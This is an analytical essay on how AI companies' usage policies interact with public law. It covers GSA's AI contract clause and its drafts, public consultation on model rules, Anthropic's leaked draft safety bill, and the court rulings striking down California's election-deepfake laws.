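The second draft appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on June 17. GSA invited comments until August 3 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the second draft with the March version in detail.

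| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and work defined in the contract or order |
| Refusals | None based on the vendor's discretionary policies | No such rule |
| Conflict with commercial terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Changes for a single order | The parties may revise the licence and several other paragraphs | Only with the contracting officer's written authorisation |
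| Foreign AI | Banned, components included | Contractors must maximise their use of American models; some foreign components allowed |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Contractors make "commercial efforts" to comply | Contractors must "ensure" compliance |

The new licence was much narrower. It limited the government to the work described in the contract and covered only the commercially available features "necessary to fulfill" that contract, according to Crowell & Moring. An agency could no longer buy a model for one job and then claim a right to use it for every lawful job.

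The override remained in June, but it would apply in fewer cases. A vendor's ban on a lawful use would contradict the licence only if the contract itself called for that use, whereas in March it would have done so in almost every case.

The stricter rule on unbiased AI posed a different risk to vendors' safety policies. Pullin and colleagues warned that a contractor could no longer excuse a biased answer by pointing to its supplier's commercial practices. They advised contractors to record when a model declined a relevant government request. An official might see political bias in a refusal that the developer intended as a safety measure. With the ban on refusals gone, this was the most likely remaining ground for a complaint.

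Industry had pushed for the narrower licence and mostly welcomed it. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, listed it among the improvements. But it objected that contractors had to pass on duties that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could not carry out. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) also noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that those duties extended to developers who might have no contract with the government. A company that publishes a model may not know that a federal contractor uses it.

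Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had serious complaints in August, many of them about open-source AI and the unbiased AI principles, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Four civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also objected to the unbiased AI principles. The groups and the companies often want opposite things from AI regulation, but neither wanted officials to decide which answers were ideological.

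### A lawful use that the vendor forbids

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants a model to monitor recipients' public social media posts and flag anyone who seems fit to work. Suppose also that this is lawful, but the vendor's policy forbids monitoring people without their consent.

Under ordinary commercial terms, the vendor prevails because its policy is part of the contract. The standard clause about federal law doesn't help the agency, because a law that permits monitoring doesn't require a company to help with it. The agency can ask for an exception or buy a different model.

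Under the March draft, the agency prevails. Its licence covers every lawful purpose, the clause overrides the vendor's policy, and the vendor may not refuse on policy grounds. The vendor would have to remove any filter that blocked the monitoring. If the model refused because of its training, however, the agency might be entitled to the monitoring but have no tool that would do it.

Under the June draft, the result depends on what the agency ordered. If it bought the model to summarise letters from recipients, monitoring recipients' social media posts falls outside the licence, regardless of the vendor's policy. If the order expressly includes social media monitoring, the agency has the better case, since the vendor agreed to supply what its policy forbids. The vendor could still argue that the licence covers only features it sells commercially, and that it does not sell this one to anyone.

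An order for something like "fraud prevention" is the hard case, because it might or might not include watching people's posts. The agency would read it broadly and the vendor narrowly, both with reasonable arguments. A vendor that cares about its ban should therefore settle the question before accepting the order. The March draft would have made that precaution useless unless the agency also agreed to narrow its licence.

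### The clause now in force

At the end of September, GSA issued the final text without waiting for formal rulemaking. It used a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations for a whole category of contracts. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule after another round of public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. White House instructions can also enter such documents. An earlier version of the same memo, from April, allowed deviations to add language required by an executive order or an OMB memorandum (GSA, 2026).

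GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts on November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). If it did so and gave vendors the 60 days Bradley described, the first vendors have until early January 2027 to accept. The objection about the 60-day wait is also much weaker now, because four months passed between the June publication and the effective date.

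When the clause applies, it overrides conflicting company policies, terms of service and click-through agreements. Will describes the changes since June without mentioning a return of the March licence or the ban on refusals, so the June answer to the benefits example probably still holds. The government may now suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. This gives an agency some leverage over a vendor that refuses a task, but the agency could have stopped using the model anyway.

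The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, and no longer covers a contractor's use of a chatbot for its own internal work. Contractors need to pass the duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. They must also warn the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. Even the March draft had a similar duty. GSA evidently wanted vendors to keep their guardrails in general, but objected to guardrails that prevented an agency from doing something lawful.

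#### Less about ideology

The requirement on unbiased AI shrank the most. The final clause asks contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and admit uncertainty. It drops the March draft's ban on intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its headline from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. She thought the change reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually.

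The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the EFF's legal director, told Will that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant, and feared that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also saw some room for political pressure, though less than in the earlier drafts. Both concerns are reasonable. A vendor can't easily design a model to pass a test whose criteria it doesn't know, and its safest response may be to make the model avoid political subjects.

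Much of the surviving sentence about accuracy comes from the July 2025 executive order, by way of the March draft. In fifteen months, language from a president's order has become a contract term for companies across the industry, although no statute prescribes that language. Congress long ago gave the executive branch broad power over purchasing, but Baker Botts doubts that this power covers the most aggressive parts of the March draft. The firm notes that three federal appeals courts have applied a stricter test to presidential orders on procurement.

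#### A definition with a known author

The final clause's definition of "government usage context" has an unusually clear origin. The June draft did not define the term. At GSA's public listening session in July, Tillipman proposed three questions for deciding which records about an agency's use of AI deserve protection: whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether many records together could reveal this even if no single record did. The final definition uses nearly the same questions, and Will notes the resemblance.

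Tillipman's proposal is the obvious explanation for this version of the clause. The proposal came first, its structure matches, and the listening session is a documented way it could have reached GSA. An older source is possible, since intelligence agencies have long worried that harmless facts become revealing in combination. The evidence that GSA borrowed from Tillipman is stronger than any evidence connecting the clause to a company's acceptable use policy. Companies clearly influenced the clause, but mostly by getting GSA to remove parts of it.

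### State and European buyers

Some states list vendors' policies without turning them into purchasing rules. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Foundational Models* page links to 24 sets of terms and guidelines from 23 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. State employees can use it to check whether a tool's terms allow a task, but the page doesn't rank the policies or endorse their bans, so it is only weak evidence that the state relies on company rules. Its entry for Meta is the Llama 2 policy, although Meta has since published policies for several newer models, so a government that relied on such a list would have to keep checking it.

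Federal purchasing rules can also weaken the effect of state law. Baker Botts gave the example of Colorado's AI Act, which requires companies that deploy certain systems to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The March draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an ideological dogma, so a vendor might have worried that GSA would object to the bias testing it did to comply with Colorado's law. A company with large federal contracts might have cut back that testing, even though the clause could not have repealed the law. GSA removed the reference to diversity in June, which made that conflict less likely.

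Public buyers in the EU can use a set of voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The full version, for high-risk systems, turns many of the AI Act's requirements into duties that the supplier owes the buyer. A lighter version covers other systems. The contract's content comes from the law, and companies' use policies play little part in it.

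Like GSA's June draft, the model clauses usefully require a written description of the system and its intended purpose, which they place in an annex. A city that wants software to sort housing applications therefore has to say so before it buys, and a supplier whose policy forbids such decisions can object before the city depends on the system.

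## Who gets a say in the rules

Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman got her wording into a federal contract clause by proposing it at a public listening session. A person who objects to a clause in OpenAI's usage policy has no such session to attend. She can write to the company, which doesn't have to answer, or switch to a model with different rules. If a legislature copies the clause into a statute, switching no longer helps, so it matters more whether anyone consulted her beforehand.

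### Four ways to write a rule

Suppose an engineer is building an app that helps autistic adults read their colleagues' expressions in meetings. OpenAI forbids inferring emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. She doesn't know whether her app counts as medical, so she wants an explicit exception for disability. Her options for getting one depend on what kind of document contains the rule.

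| Document | Who may comment | Who decides | Must they give reasons? | What an objector can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Anyone the company chooses to hear | The company | No | Use another model, or appeal a penalty if the company allows it |
| EU Code of Practice | People and groups that registered in advance and met the AI Office's criteria | Independent chairs write it; the Commission and member states assess it | The chairs explained their drafts but owed nobody an individual reply | Companies can decline to sign; others can press for a revision |
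| Federal contract clause | Anyone, when the agency invites comments | The agency | Less strictly than for ordinary regulations | Vendors can refuse the contract or sue; the public seldom can |
| Statute | Anyone can write to a member; committees choose witnesses | Elected legislators | No, though committees often publish analyses | Vote, seek an amendment, or sue on constitutional grounds |

A legislature does not have to explain its decisions to the engineer, and a committee can refuse to hear her. The legislature's authority comes from elections, and a later legislature can add her exception. Agency staff are not elected, so the law requires them to listen to the public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before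 it decides. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The Act exempts government contracts, so she would have weaker rights against GSA's AI clause than against an ordinary regulation. A company does not face elections and has no duty to consider what she says.

An open comment period doesn't give everyone equal weight either. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded 10,452 that were less than two pages long, including 8,327 from individuals, because earlier research suggested that such comments seldom contain much of substance. That is a sensible choice in a study of evidence, and former Environmental Protection Agency officials have told researchers that they value data and technical recommendations. But it would have excluded the engineer's one-page account of what happens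 in meetings, and a busy official might well disregard that account too.

### The case that copying weakens democracy

A company writes a use restriction to suit its product, lawyers and reputation, and outsiders have no right to see a draft. When a legislator wants to regulate the same subject some years later, a text already exists that the industry accepts and lobbyists are ready to explain. By the time the public reaches a hearing, the company has already shaped what counts as the problem and which solutions look normal, and the discussion is about amendments. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Voyager*, make a similar point about AI laws in general, which define harm "often before anyone knows who will be affected".

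California's SB 1119 partly fits this description. Legislators tightened the bill in many places but kept the ballot measure's five factors for assessing risk, in the same order. The people who chose those factors probably had more influence over the risk clause than anyone who testified about it, although a campaign group wrote the measure with a company's support.

The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin made a related complaint in *Boilerplate* (2013), a book about standard-form contracts. Her main examples are clauses that make customers give up the right to sue in court or to join a class action. Legislatures and courts created those rights in public, and a company can cancel them for millions of people with a form that hardly anyone reads. Radin calls this "democratic degradation".

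Acceptable use policies fit Radin's argument only in part. Users can't negotiate them, and OpenAI's ban on campaigning takes away a freedom that the law leaves to its customers. But losing one chatbot for one purpose is a smaller loss than being unable to sue over an injury. Radin also worries about private terms displacing public law, whereas in migration public law adopts them. Someone who shares her concern might welcome that, because elected officials then get to vote on the rule. Or they might think the vote comes too late to make up for how the company wrote it.

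#### Older private rules in public law

Legislatures have long adopted private texts. American cities enact building and electrical codes written by private associations, and federal regulations incorporate thousands of technical standards by reference, so a business may have to obey a document that the regulation only names. Nina Mendelson, in *Private Control over Access to the Law* (2014), objects that people often have to pay to read such standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to give access to several toy safety standards because they form part of EU law.

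Anyone can read a usage policy for free, so Mendelson's objection about access hardly applies. The bigger difference is who writes the rules. A standards committee usually includes competing companies and often public officials, and it has procedures for dealing with objections, whereas Anthropic writes its policy alone. A legislature that copied a usage policy would therefore be adopting one company's preferences rather than a negotiated text like a building code.

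American law limits how lawmakers can borrow private rules. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. Federal agencies that incorporate a private standard must specify an edition, and later changes don't bind anyone until the agency adopts them. Congress could therefore copy Anthropic's ban on tracking people as it stood in November 2026, but a statute that bound everyone to future versions of Anthropic's policy would face a serious constitutional challenge.

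### What researchers know about industry influence

Critics often describe company influence over legislation as regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. On that definition, a legislature that copies a good rule from a company has not been captured, but the democratic objection still applies.

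Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In each interview, the lead researcher showed a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control of information in 9. One expert said that announcements of voluntary practices, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because it costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. That would give companies a motive to turn their own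 use restrictions into law, although the staffer was not speaking of use restrictions in particular.

These are perceptions from a small sample that the researchers recruited partly through searches and referrals, and a table of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that regulation would be too weak or never arrive. That fear doesn't fit migration very well, because a company whose bans become law ends up with more regulation. It fits better if the company's rule replaces a stricter one, as Microsoft's critics said happened with facial recognition in Washington.

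One academic complained that the focus on text and images let companies keep police and military uses out of the discussion. Two years later, Anthropic did more than any legislator to bring those two subjects to public attention, so a company can evidently widen a debate as well as narrow it.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a harsher view in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They searched news coverage of large AI events for known methods of corporate influence and found 27 patterns. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares the techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are a reasonable source for what companies attempt, but a poor one for whether a law would have come out differently without the attempt, which must be shown to claim that company policies migrate into law.

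Companies also lobby against each other. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the state Senate's version of a safety bill, while OpenAI objected and recommended a requirement like one in an Illinois bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour safety rules. A rival group with wealthy backers planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). This rivalry exposes legislators to competing views, but both come from organisations with a great deal of money.

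### Three replies

**A vote supplies consent.** Legislators often take text from unions, charities and other states, and a statute doesn't become illegitimate because a pressure group wrote the first draft. On this view, elected members must know what they are voting on, be able to amend it, and be able to repeal it. California's legislature did amend SB 1119 heavily. I think this is the best answer when there was a vote and the rule is no harder than usual to change later. It doesn't work for GSA's clause, because nobody voted on it, and it only partly works for OpenAI's ballot proposal, under which a single vote would have made later amendments harder.

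AI companies know things that legislators don't, such as what people try to do with their models, which requests are common and which bans are unworkable. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is desirable for this reason. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) agrees that policymakers need outside expertise, but warns that the dominant companies supplying it "are not disinterested".

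The study of public comments found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. If developers have special knowledge, they don't seem to put much of it on the public record in a form that others can check. They may describe their own experience without citing anything, which a count of citations would miss, or they may share what they know only in private meetings. A legislator considering a company's rule could reasonably ask for the abuse figures behind it and publish them.

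**A private limit may protect people when the government won't.** Anthropic's limit on mass domestic surveillance, for example, protects protesters whose location records the government can lawfully buy. But the protesters have no say in that limit and can't enforce it, and Anthropic could drop it without telling them. They therefore have reason to want the limit in a statute too.

### Polls on the disputed bans

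The public agrees with some of the companies' rules and not with others. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 American adults on AI at work. It found that 71% opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision and 70% opposed using it to analyse workers' facial expressions. In late 2020 Ipsos polled people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and found that 61% opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported them.

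In a Pew survey from November 2021, 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, and 27% thought it would be bad. OpenAI's ban on live biometric identification may therefore be stricter than many Americans would choose.

All of these surveys are several years old and predate the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They also asked what people thought of particular uses, not who should decide whether to allow them. Someone can oppose autonomous weapons and still think that a supplier has no right to refuse them to an elected government.

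### Experiments in asking the public

Developers have tried to consult the public in more depth than a poll allows, though mostly about how models should behave rather than what users may do.

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winning project, by Andrew Konya and colleagues, developed guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Participants discussed each subject online, and software identified points of agreement between different groups. GPT-4 turned these into draft clauses, which experts and the public revised. The team could run the process in two weeks with more than 1,500 people for around $10,000. Support for the finished guidelines ranged from 75% to 81%, and was at least 70% across groups divided by age, race, religion or party.

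These results weaken the excuse that consultation is too slow or expensive for a fast-moving company. But OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the experiments to be binding. It set up a team to continue the work, though no change to its usage policy is known to have come from the grants.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with those Anthropic had written. They trained one small model on each set. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less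 social bias on a standard test.

The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. The engineer with the app for autistic adults might welcome this principle, but it would not change what the usage policy lets her build.

OpenAI's collective alignment project of August 2025 came closer to addressing the disputed uses. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and adopted some of the resulting changes. It declined to loosen its approach to tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. That decision may have been wise, but it shows that the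 participants had only an advisory role on a subject where OpenAI's ban on campaigning is stricter than the law.

#### Drafting the EU Code

More people took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, and companies now follow its rules. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024. They split into four working groups under 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, who published three drafts and took written comments on each before the final version came out in July 2025.

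Developers had better access than most other participants, including separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that others had far fewer chances to speak. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that companies had to assess to those they could merely consider. Reporters Without Borders left the process around that time, saying the draft neglected the risks to reliable information.

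The critics got some of what they wanted, since the final text directs companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers. It is hard to say how much any one group changed the text. But participants could compare the drafts and see which suggestions had been dropped, which nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do with those companies' usage policies.

Ordinary people can also contribute more than general preferences. Gaikwad and colleagues gave 24 participants, most of them new to the subject, an AI tool for reading two bills on AI. When asked what they would change, the participants mostly wanted to know what a bill covered, how its licensing would work and who would enforce it, which are questions a drafter would ask. But they rarely opened the sources behind the tool's answers, so such a tool could also mislead them.

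### Anthropic's confidential draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill on catastrophic risk that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The company had offered Congress finished text before the public knew about it. The bill regulated developers rather than what users may do with a model, so this is not a case of an acceptable use policy becoming law.

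The ideas themselves were public. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to leave state laws in place unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026). Its framework from that month would have let governments block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It also proposed penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

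#### How the draft would have worked

An evaluator would be registered with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay it as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If the evaluator found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the risk was imminent, it would have to report the risk to Commerce within 72 hours.

Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and meet the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53 (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

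The draft bill would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. It would therefore have displaced much of the state law from which Anthropic had taken its thresholds.

#### The backlash

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. He found Anthropic's version better on security and on the risks of automated AI research, but much weaker overall. Under Anthropic's version, evaluators needed no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

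Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that under it, the judge had to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators under the draft, and with state laws overridden, only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that only a few congressional offices received it. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful burden of proof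 for blocking a model but was open to changing the threshold. Mowshowitz thought the reply missed the main problem, that Anthropic had offered such a weak text even as a starting point.

The text might have governed the whole industry, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December that he had not read it and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

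Companies and campaign groups often write draft bills for legislators, and Anthropic says it was answering requests. But its procedure compares badly with that of Obernolte and Trahan, who released a discussion draft in June. A safety group criticised that draft in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), weeks before they introduced the bill. Critics of Anthropic's draft won a promise of revision just as quickly, but only because somebody leaked the draft. Amodei has since returned to arguing in public. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a new letter to Congress and a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

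### Private regulators

The draft's use of evaluators resembles an older proposal to give private bodies a formal role in regulation. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments set the goals and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. A government might then supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulators who want customers might help them cheat, which is close to Bullock's objection to Anthropic's draft. Their answer depends on a well-funded government that watches the regulators and can take away their licences, whereas the draft let evaluators certify themselves.

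*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. In return, those developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over their customers' misuse of a model.

Acceptable use policies are supposed to prevent misuse by customers. If a fraudster clones a woman's voice and empties her father's bank account, the father might today sue the developer for careless safeguards and let a jury judge them. Under Ball's proposal, a certified developer would be protected from that claim. Ball includes measures to stop certifiers from competing by lowering their standards, and a specialist may well judge a filter better than a jury would. But the father would lose his claim under a system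 that only the developer chose to join.

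## Whether company rules make good law

A rule can come from an open and fair process and still work badly as a statute. Anthropic's policy forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company knows roughly what it means by this, can warn a user before closing an account, and can rewrite the sentence next month. The same sentence could work badly if a state copied it word for word and added a $1,000 fine.

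### What a statute has to settle

Judges would first have to decide what the forbidden act is. A novelist who has Claude play a prisoner under interrogation may be cruel to it for hours, and it's unclear whether cruelty for the sake of a novel is "needless". The statute would also have to say who must obey it, because the person typing the insults might be a tester following her employer's script. It would need exceptions, at least for researchers who mistreat models to study how they respond.

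Anthropic can read its own logs and act on a suspicion, but a prosecutor would have to obtain the logs lawfully and prove the case. Any fine should be proportionate to the harm, which is hard to judge while people disagree about whether models can be harmed. The accused would need a court that could overrule the prosecutor, and the legislature would need a practical way to amend the law if it was applied to people it wasn't meant to cover.

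The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made similar demands of all legislation in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He thought rules fail as law if, among other things, people can't understand them, obeying them is impossible, or officials enforce something different from the written text. He also objected to rules that change too often for people to plan around them.

American courts enforce some of these demands through the Constitution. They can strike down a law whose prohibitions are too vague, and they are stricter when the law restricts speech. Anthropic's clause does not have to meet this standard, because the Constitution restrains governments, not private companies.

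### Why companies draft broadly

A broad policy moves responsibility from the company to the user, because the more it forbids, the more often the company can say that the user broke the agreement. Klyman points to Meta's Llama licences, which require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied the terms of 86 AI tools and found that virtually all let the provider demand compensation from users who break their promises, even unwittingly.

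Companies also have a reputational reason to write broad rules. AI21 Labs and Inflection banned misinformation outright, while the Technology Innovation Institute banned only verifiable disinformation intended to cause harm. The institute's version would make a better statute because a court can hear evidence about whether a statement is false and what the speaker intended. An outright ban is more useful to a company that wants to cut off an embarrassing customer quickly, without arguing about the facts.

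Broad wording also helps against misuse that filters can't catch. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives the example of a phishing email that looks exactly like an honest one. Under a broad policy, the developer can respond to a new kind of scam without revising the policy first, and it can reopen an account it closed by mistake.

In a statute, the same breadth lets prosecutors, or anyone else the law allows to sue, choose whom to punish. People may also avoid lawful speech that is close to what the statute bans, because the penalty for a mistake could be far worse than losing an account.

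Legislatures sometimes write very broad rules. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices without listing them, and it has lasted because decades of decisions have given those words a fairly settled meaning. A clause copied from a usage policy would at first have no such decisions to settle its meaning.

### Political deception in a policy and in a statute

On September 17, 2024, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on election deepfakes that were about as broad as an AI company's rules. The state did not need to take the idea from an AI company, because it had restricted deceptive videos of candidates since 2019.

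AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and with malice distributing election communications with "materially deceptive content" within 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The companion law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label similar content.

For comparison, Google's policy forbids users to facilitate misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes in order to deceive. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), and the last column of the table lists his objections to the law.

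| Question | Google's policy | AB 2839 | The judge's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the act? | Misleading claims about democratic processes, made to deceive | Realistic fake audio or video "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in a result | Whether a fake harms a candidate depends on who sees it |
| Who must obey? | Every user of Google's generative AI | Everyone, with easier rules for candidates and broadcasters | The law favours some speakers over others |
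| What are the exceptions? | Google may allow educational, artistic and other valuable uses | Satire, if it carries a prominent label | The label could fill the whole screen |
| What needs proof? | Whatever satisfies Google | Knowledge and malice, but no actual injury | Fraud requires actual injury |
| What is the penalty? | Loss of access, subject to appeal | Damages, legal fees and court orders | Almost anyone who received the content could sue |

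#### One parody under both rules

Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, posted a mock campaign advertisement on July 26, 2024, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. Governor Newsom said that such a video should be illegal. Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed the laws, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers.

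A legislator had introduced the bill in February, as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) notes, so it was not a response to Kohls. But his video became the test of what the bill covered.

If Kohls had made the video with a Google tool, Google would have decided whether he meant to deceive anyone. It might have accepted the parody label or made an artistic exception. If it had refused, it would have owed him no explanation, and he could have made the same video with another company's model.

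Under AB 2839, Kohls would have needed to know whether the law covered his video before he posted it. At oral argument, the state's own lawyer took no position on that question, and Mendez treated this as evidence that the law was too vague for anyone to follow. Even the video's effect on Harris's campaign was a matter of opinion, because a voter who already disliked her might enjoy it, while another might feel sympathy for her.

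The satire exception didn't help either, because it required a label saying the video "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", in letters so large they could fill the screen. Mendez wrote that the label "would kill the joke". Kohls's lawyers say the legislature had replaced an outright exception for satire with the label requirement.

#### What the court accepted

Mendez agreed with California that political deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them, citing the fake Biden robocalls that told people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But because AB 2839 restricted political speech based on its content, California also had to show that the law was the least restrictive way to protect elections.

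Mendez named several narrower laws that might be valid. California could prohibit false statements about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates who suffered real harm. Anthropic's ban on voter suppression is closer to these suggestions than Google's clause, though much of what Anthropic forbids was already illegal.

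The narrower laws would not cover some serious lies, such as a fake recording of a candidate admitting to bribery that appears the night before an election. The recording would not mislead anyone about where to vote, and the candidate could sue for defamation only after losing. Mendez relied partly on fact-checking tools such as Community Notes on X, but California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to correct them. That worry is reasonable in a case like this, although AB 2839 was a very broad response to it.

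AB 2839 also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but permitted fakes that flattered one. A government can rarely favour one viewpoint over another, but a company often can. Masnick (2026) notes that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* made clear that the First Amendment protects content moderation. That case concerned social media, so it is less certain how it applies to a chatbot's terms. Google could probably still ban attacks on candidates and allow praise, though that would be unwise.

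The judge first blocked AB 2839 temporarily in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). His final order of August 29, 2025 prevents California from enforcing the law against Kohls and the two other plaintiffs, one of them the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The order doesn't formally protect anyone else, so another satirist could cite the ruling but would have to bring her own case to get an order.

#### The law on platforms

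AB 2655 failed for a different reason. Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported the ruling on August 6. AB 2655 covered platforms with at least a million users in California and required them to answer users' reports within 36 hours. If the reported content met the law's definition, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours or label it.

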